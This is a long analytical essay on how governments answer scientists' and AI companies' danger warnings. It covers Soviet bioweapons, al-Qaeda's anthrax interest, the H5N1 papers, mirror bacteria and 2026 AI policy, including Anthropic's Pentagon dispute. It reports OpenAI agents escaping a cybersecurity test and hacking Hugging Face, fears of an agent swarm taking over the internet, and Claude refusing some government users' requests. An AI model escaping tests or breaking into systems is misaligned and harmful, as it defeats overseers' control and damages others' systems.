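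Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov would have argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to create new germs. If so, a danger warning helped produce the Soviet program, but it came from a Soviet scientist who wanted the program. Several of his colleagues said he had no personal interest in weapons.

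This account of the memorandum comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had heard about the text from friends but never read it. He said that Ovchinnikov had modeled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons, which is hard to believe, since fission was unknown until that December. Pasechnik may have had the wrong year for a real letter, such as Flerov's. The original documents on the Soviet program remain classified, so historians have little evidence to check his account against.

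Ovchinnikov also needed a military ally and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ weapons program. Smirnov faced opposition from officials who thought germ weapons were pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas suggests that the American renunciation may at first have strengthened their case, since Washington had said the weapons lacked military usefulness. But Smirnov could answer that the Americans had lied and moved the work to companies and universities. Intelligence officers who habitually exaggerated American strength would have supported him.

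Western scientists' published results had a clearer influence than their warnings. Aleksandr Baev, who helped set up the first Soviet laboratory for the genetics of microorganisms, recalled that a 1969 paper in *Nature* from Jonathan Beckwith's group, on isolating a set of bacterial genes, had caught his attention. He also noticed that Congress had given $10 million to geneticists "represented by" Lederberg. Beckwith and his colleagues had used their announcement to warn that governments might misuse genetic engineering, but Baev did not mention the warning.

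The Soviet program had learned from American publications before. Leitenberg says it benefited after 1945, especially from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime program. He does not name them, but Rosebury's best-known books of those years were a technical study of airborne infection and *Peace or Pestilence*, a 1949 plea against biological warfare. If Leitenberg means these two, one of the books that helped the Soviet program was a danger warning, though the technical study was probably more useful. The Pentagon also published details of its germ munitions in 1962 and 1972, and Soviet designers apparently copied them.

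Lederberg's Geneva speech is the Western warning that most plausibly had some influence. It came at the right time, and Soviet diplomats sat on the committee he addressed. Yet neither Leitenberg nor Zilinskas includes it among the causes. Leitenberg also found that nearly every line of research in the new Soviet program followed something visible in the American program before 1969. Soviet weapons scientists had had a program since 1928 and would have seen the uses of genetics without Lederberg's help.

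American intelligence may also have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about chemical and biological research, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the American program was continuing in secret. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggests that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that the deception had not affected the larger decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might still have made more of one weapon because of false reports.

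Whatever the agent's effect, everyone Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed from the secret Soviet laboratories had also attended KGB briefings about a continuing American program. When four Soviet officials visited the former American facilities in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had shown real restraint, but Soviet officials either did not believe this or found it useful not to believe it.

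### Two stories about enemies taking the hint

People who worry about attention hazards often tell a story about Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who led Unit 731, Japan's biological warfare unit. In 1925, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to ban the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. Ishii supposedly concluded that a weapon must be worth having if countries saw a need to ban it.

Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* repeats this story, but also says that Ishii promoted germs to his superiors as cheaper than conventional weapons and collected foreign research on a long tour that began in 1928, so he had other arguments and sources of information. The usual version describes his private reasoning but quotes nothing he wrote in the 1920s, so it may be an appealing explanation added later, perhaps by Ishii himself.

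The Protocol did give germ weapons some publicity. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) examines why Poland insisted on adding bacteriological weapons to an agreement about gas. But the Soviet Union also set up a germ weapons program around 1928, which Zilinskas attributes to the epidemics that had devastated Russian armies and to their experience of German gas attacks. A government could get the idea from a war as easily as from a treaty. The Ishii story may be true, but it is too weak to support a general rule about warnings.

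The al-Qaeda story has much better evidence. In 2001 a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought a computer in Kabul, and a US intelligence official confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used it (Taipei Times, 2002). It contained a message of April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, to its military commander, Mohammed Atef. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces the text. Zawahiri wrote that they had learned of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them easily from available materials.

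The two men started a program the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. This is close to a direct admission of an attention hazard.

Even so, Zawahiri probably exaggerated the warnings' influence. Harmouch (2026) traces al-Qaeda's interest to an ambition for weapons of mass destruction that predated the September 2001 attacks by years. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a religious duty several months before Zawahiri's message. Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* adds that the group wanted a deterrent against the United States and that frustration with its nuclear efforts may have led it to biological weapons. Al-Qaeda already wanted such weapons, and the warnings seem to have shown it which kind to try.

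Zawahiri also says he was interested in the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A warning can often omit that claim and still persuade officials to protect the public. The claim was also misleading in this case, since al-Qaeda never managed to produce a working anthrax weapon.

### The bird flu papers

Governments faced the problem again in 2011, when two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. With NIH funding, the researchers were trying to learn whether it could cause a pandemic. Fouchier described his virus as probably one of the most dangerous that anyone could make.

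In December 2011 the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Its biosecurity board, a group of outside experts, had recommended this. The request was not binding. The plan also required a way to give the full papers to health officials and scientists who needed them, and nobody found one that worked.

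Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication. The American board reversed its advice in March after reading revised versions of both papers and learning that Fouchier's virus was less deadly in ferrets than early reports had suggested. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do so. Supporters of publication argued that the results would help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

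The Dutch government then used its export rules, as American officials had with cryptography. It told Fouchier that he needed a license to send his paper to an American journal, because that meant exporting sensitive technology. He argued that the rules' exemption for basic research covered his paper, but applied under protest. The government granted the license in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court upheld the license requirement in 2013. Two years later an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the government had been right.

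The state claimed the power to decide who could read a scientific paper, then made it available to everyone. The dispute also made the experiments famous, so anyone looking for dangerous research would have heard of them.

Some restraint did follow. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work in January 2012 and kept it going for a year. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories with other germs, the US government stopped funding experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for such proposals. This counts as fairly strong restraint, since the government was limiting research it had been funding.

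### A warning about something nobody can make yet

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone knew how to build one. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and all known life uses the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set. Immune systems might not recognize it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

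Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how the group warning about mirror bacteria, which included two Nobel laureates, published a 299-page technical report. Until a few weeks earlier, scientists had mostly discussed the danger in small private meetings. Discussing it privately kept the idea from people who might be drawn to it, but could not stop researchers and funders who had never heard the argument against it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the authors had worked toward mirror life before deciding against it. They did not believe anyone was still actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

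The scientists who warned about mirror life could speak with less risk because the technology was far away. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author, told BBC Science Focus that making mirror life would take both the ingredients and the recipe, and that "we don't have either yet". A funder could refuse a grant immediately, but a malicious reader could not act on the idea for years. Publishing was still risky, because a patient state with a good laboratory now knew that experts considered the organism extremely dangerous.

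However, a state would have less reason to want mirror bacteria than most other weapons. Ruslan Medzhitov, another author, told the immunologists' association AAI (2025) that they could be "devastating for the entire world" if they got out of control. A country could hardly expect them to stop at its own border. The warning therefore described a danger with little advantage for a state, as long as officials believed that nobody could control the bacteria or protect their own side.

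So far scientific bodies and funders have responded with caution. In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. This time they openly discussed biological weapons, and also how to ban or regulate mirror life. Cobb, who took part, thought it important to have such debates before a technology was commercialized. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at making mirror organisms.

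These measures depend on voluntary cooperation. A private foundation cannot stop another funder, and a UNESCO committee cannot bind governments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger government action. It thought that regulating the technologies needed to make mirror bacteria would take more discussion. Some of those technologies also have medical uses, since mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting drugs, so governments would have to decide how close researchers may come to making a living mirror cell.

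## How have governments answered AI developers' warnings?

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had given up trying to make them, but AI developers have kept building and selling the technology they warn about. Some of the governments they warn are also their customers.

### A reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a government agency should license the most powerful models.

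In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). He used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share their safety test results. This was mild state control, since a company that had reported could still release what it liked. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois notes in *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

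The one clear act of restraint in those years came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, according to the White House's account of their meeting, that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That limit binds the states that accepted it, but arms control specialists had long wanted it, so the AI companies deserve little credit.

In December 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that Biden officials had advised him that spring not to fund AI start-ups, because the government meant to work closely with two or three large companies and control the technology through them. Andreessen said he objected that universities everywhere taught the mathematics behind AI, and the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to that mathematics.

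Andreessen had come out for Trump by the time he told this story. He named none of the officials, and nobody has published a record of the conversation. His account doesn't match the administration's public policy. Biden's order told agencies to promote competition in AI, and in July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting models that anyone can download. Officials would also have needed a new law, since the rule that makes privately produced information secret as soon as it is created covers only nuclear weapons and materials. If Andreessen remembered correctly, someone in the government had the atomic precedent in mind, but he described only a remark in a meeting, not a government action.

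### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The company gave it only to selected organizations, to find and repair flaws in their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. Holding back the model made Anthropic's warning more convincing than a signed statement would have been, and officials could check the warning by trying the model.

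The White House was ready to sign an order on such models in late May and had already invited leading AI executives when it abruptly postponed the event (Lennett 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump had withdrawn the draft amid worries that it would make American companies less competitive (law firm Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). He signed a nearly identical version on June 2.

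The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets its threshold for powerful models by their hacking ability alone. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create classified tests of how well a model can attack computers. The NSA's director decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn exactly how officials judged its model.

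Those duties all fall on government agencies. Companies do not have to ask whether a model is covered, give officials confidential early access or help choose the other trusted partners. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray says the framework, though voluntary in form, contains significant machinery for oversight. The firm calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

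The order's assurance against compulsory licensing is also limited. Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorizes a licensing requirement, so officials can still use any power they have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

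Mythos probably contributed to the order, although Trump named no model, company or warning in it. Lewis Brisbois attributes the change of policy to the arrival of new frontier models, and the order's timing and concern with hacking both fit Mythos. Its plan to give trusted partners early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure also closely resembles what Anthropic was already doing with Project Glasswing. It is much harder to tell whether officials were responding to Anthropic's warning or to the model's capabilities, because they learned of both at once.

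The June order combined mild state control with plans for the state to use the technology. The White House wanted agencies to help local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get AI tools to defend their systems, including covered models where appropriate. The order did not limit American agencies' own use of the models, such as the NSA's reported use of Mythos on Chinese networks.

### The September warnings

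That summer a large group of OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Warnings from inside AI companies soon became much blunter. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* recounts.

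Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest case on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in calls for a pause, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

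Amodei proposed three steps, which did not include a halt to training. First, every frontier company would host outside evaluators and give them the same access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. He committed Anthropic to doing this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman agreed within hours, and on September 23 he called for shared standards for frontier AI in an address to the UN Security Council.

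The Trump administration's replies were about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that month that the United States could not stop because China would keep going, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Axios). Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Bessent made the same argument that Sears found behind the failure to bring atomic weapons under international control.

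The companies' own statements had partly supported that reply. Amodei's plan included keeping the American lead and maintaining export controls against China, and in November he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He thought the lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety, but an official could agree with him about China and still reject the rest of his argument.

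### An accord and a task force

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, alongside xAI founder Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's findings. The signatories added that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

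Trump called the voluntary accord on AI standards "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

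Here a government considered a warning and proceeded anyway. Amodei took a kinder view, pointing out that the accord recommended steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had asked for. He also welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. The hotline doesn't limit either country, but it starts to build the understanding between governments that he had listed last.

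On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, as another of its heads. The choice of Clayton suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a matter of national security, but Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Without defined powers, the task force is hard to count as state control so far.

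### What the companies asked for on November 30

The companies tried again on November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the pace of frontier development generally. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

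Anthropic adopted a much weaker version for itself. It promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Waiting 14 days instead of 60 makes some sense if Anthropic fears losing ground to rivals that do not wait at all, but it also shows how little the company thinks it can do alone.

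OpenAI wanted companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that OpenAI would track progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models did. Altman and Brockman did not say what number it would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A legislature could hardly turn the proposal into law without those details.

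In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also named the national interest as one of the ways they look at AI. They wrote that countries had a growing stake in developing the most capable systems and that AI was already strengthening national security. A defense official would find reasons in the piece both to slow down and to buy more AI.

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis asked for less, endorsing a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

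Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, was still a bill.

### Whose interests do the warnings serve?

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which a powerful company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that big labs with one family of models could absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

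Sacks is right that such costs weigh most on small firms, but Amodei was writing about frontier AI, and a law that applied only to the most capable models would spare nearly all of the firms Sacks was worried about. An incumbent seeking protection from competitors would also be unlikely to ask for stricter state laws and full liability. The speed limit is easier to criticize as a protection for incumbents. If every company must wait between models, whoever is ahead when the rule begins is more likely to stay ahead, and in September Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, judged that Anthropic was winning the race. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to leaving the remedy to the competitors.

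Others thought the warnings were aimed at investors. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press in September that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favor and a chance to set their own safety terms when they needed capital for stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as military AI systems that kill people. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for years. Its shares began trading on November 19, and it made its most demanding proposals eleven days later, so the wish for a successful listing cannot be the whole explanation.

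Alex Bores, a New York legislator, instead accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Those efforts are in tension with Sacks's charge, since a company hoping to burden its rivals with audits would presumably support them. But both accusations might be true of a company that wants only the rules it has written itself.

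Many people who take the danger seriously thought Amodei was asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it was serious, and then negotiate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei on liability and on leaving states free to act, but thought the safety standard Anthropic held up for others to match was badly inadequate.

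### Europe and China

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption protects that kind of testing. This is state control under a published law, close to what Anthropic says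 it wants from Washington. But the restraint is incomplete, because the act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes.

China has announced AI controls but has not yet passed the law. On November 3 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Nothing connects the essay to warnings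 from Chinese developers, and it does not commit the government to anything, but it gives some reason to doubt Bessent's certainty about what China will do.

### Which response has dominated?

US officials have mostly considered the warnings and carried on. They have added some state control and increased government use of the models, but as of December 2026 they had not taken over a lab and had adopted almost no limits that also bound the government. The heaviest US intervention, the June export order, lasted about two weeks. Other US pressure has been less formal, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the NSA's reported review of unreleased models. Europe has chosen state control, and China says it will.

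Governments' responses seem to have depended on the kind of danger. Within two months of Anthropic's warning about hacking, the White House had given the NSA a role in judging new models. More companies warned, in stronger language, that people might lose control of AI altogether, and those warnings led to an accord without penalties. Officials could watch Mythos break into a computer, and they had an agency that wanted to learn how it did so. To act on the warnings about losing control, they would have had to trust a forecast, slow down an industry that was driving economic growth, and believe that China might slow down too.

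## If AI is as dangerous as its makers say, should they control it?

The US government's longest fight with an AI developer was over a contract and began months before the June order. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for two purposes. Officials threatened to compel the company, then excluded it from military work. The dispute drew wide attention because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and critics asked why any government would let a company set conditions on the use of such a technology.

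### The contract and the two refusals

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than its ordinary ones, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets with no person involved. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon did not then see these limits as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while the limits were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

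In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

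Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. Better engineering might one day remove that objection. He objected to surveillance because the law had not kept up, which only new laws could fix. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

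Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon worsened after US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic official discussed the raid with an executive at Palantir, which supplies Claude to the military. The executive concluded that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Anthropic denied objecting. The California court, apparently describing the same incident, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon his company had no objection.

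### Threats and exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. that Friday to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since Hegseth could not consistently call Anthropic a danger to national security and Claude essential to it.

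The government excluded Anthropic instead of using the Defense Production Act to appropriate its technology. On February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

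Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that run Claude. Government lawyers later described the supply chain risk designation much more narrowly. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports their assurance that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

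The formal designation, dated March 3, relied on a memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, that described Anthropic as a "hostile party". The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By mid-April White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might use Mythos.

The immediate cause of the designation was a disagreement over contract terms, not a danger warning. In April, three appeals judges declined to suspend the designation and called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces their order. OpenAI had also warned that AI might cause human extinction, but it reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of February 27.

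Still, officials had noticed what Anthropic was saying. Michael complained in his memo that the company had become increasingly hostile in the press, and the government's file on the case included a long essay by Amodei about the dangers of AI. Two courts later disagreed about how much the company's public statements had mattered.

### Two courts, two accounts of the motive

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in California. The other went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers sabotage by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier.

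On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that once a model was on the Pentagon's systems, the company could not change it, shut it down or see what users asked it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in public. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

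On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because the Pentagon had acted against Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

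Katsas's concern about reliability is reasonable, though the evidence for it looks thin. One refusal the government cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a stronger argument for the government's side, which is that a supplier able to withhold an important technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk for the military even if it never intends sabotage. This risk is a good reason to find another supplier, but it applies to most companies that sell the Pentagon something it cannot easily replace.

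Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Both rulings can stand because the cases involve different laws, but they have very different implications for developers who are thinking of warning the public. If Katsas is right about the motive, a company can freely criticize the government's AI policy, provided it accepts the government's terms or does without government business. If Lin is right, the company suffered for the criticism itself, and other companies have reason to keep quiet.

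On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Such forecasts deserve some caution, because Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, predicted in March that the designation would not stick, and one version of it had lasted more than eight months.

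### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, published the best-known argument for the government's side within days of the designation. He wanted to know what followed if people took Amodei's comparison with nuclear weapons literally. His argument has four premises:

1. AI is, or will become, as powerful as nuclear weapons. In January Amodei had said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
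2. Weapons that powerful limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States could bomb Iran, but it could not attack North Korea in the same way.
3. A company that controls such a technology, and decides how the military may use it, is building a power that could rival the state.
4. A state that can prevent this will not tolerate it.

Thompson concluded that Anthropic must accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president. Otherwise, he argued, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

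Thompson admitted that current models were nowhere near rivaling the US military, so his argument depends on where AI is heading. Someone who expects AI to become a useful but ordinary technology can reject the first premise. Amodei can't easily reject it, which is why the argument matters for anyone who warns that AI is dangerous.

But his conclusion is weaker than it may sound. A subordinate company can still be private and very profitable, as the makers of fighter jets are. The argument supports state authority over how a weapon is used, but state ownership of the company would need further justification.

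Thompson is mostly predicting how powerful governments behave. He told the talk show TBPN that he was not judging whether the government's response was good or bad. But in his essay he also made claims about what is right, writing that he would rather such power belong to the US government than to Amodei, and that elected officials should decide how to limit AI surveillance.

Readers interpreted the argument differently. Gruber (2026), a technology writer, read it as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism". Gruber also noted that Congress was absent from the dispute, which makes the Pentagon's demands harder to defend as democratic.

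The economist Noah Smith, who calls Amodei a friend, reached a similar conclusion in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He argued that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, since it cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private army can defeat it. Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If AI becomes more powerful than those weapons, he wrote, governments can't be expected to let a company fully control it. He thought AI companies would have to either submit to the state or try to overthrow it, and recommended submitting.

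### Replies to Thompson

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, agreed that the government had a point. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he wrote that a manufacturer may reasonably say it has not certified a fighter jet above a certain altitude, but that it would be much stranger for the manufacturer to forbid the air force to fly that high. Anthropic's limits seemed to him more like the ban, and he thought the military should probably not accept such terms.

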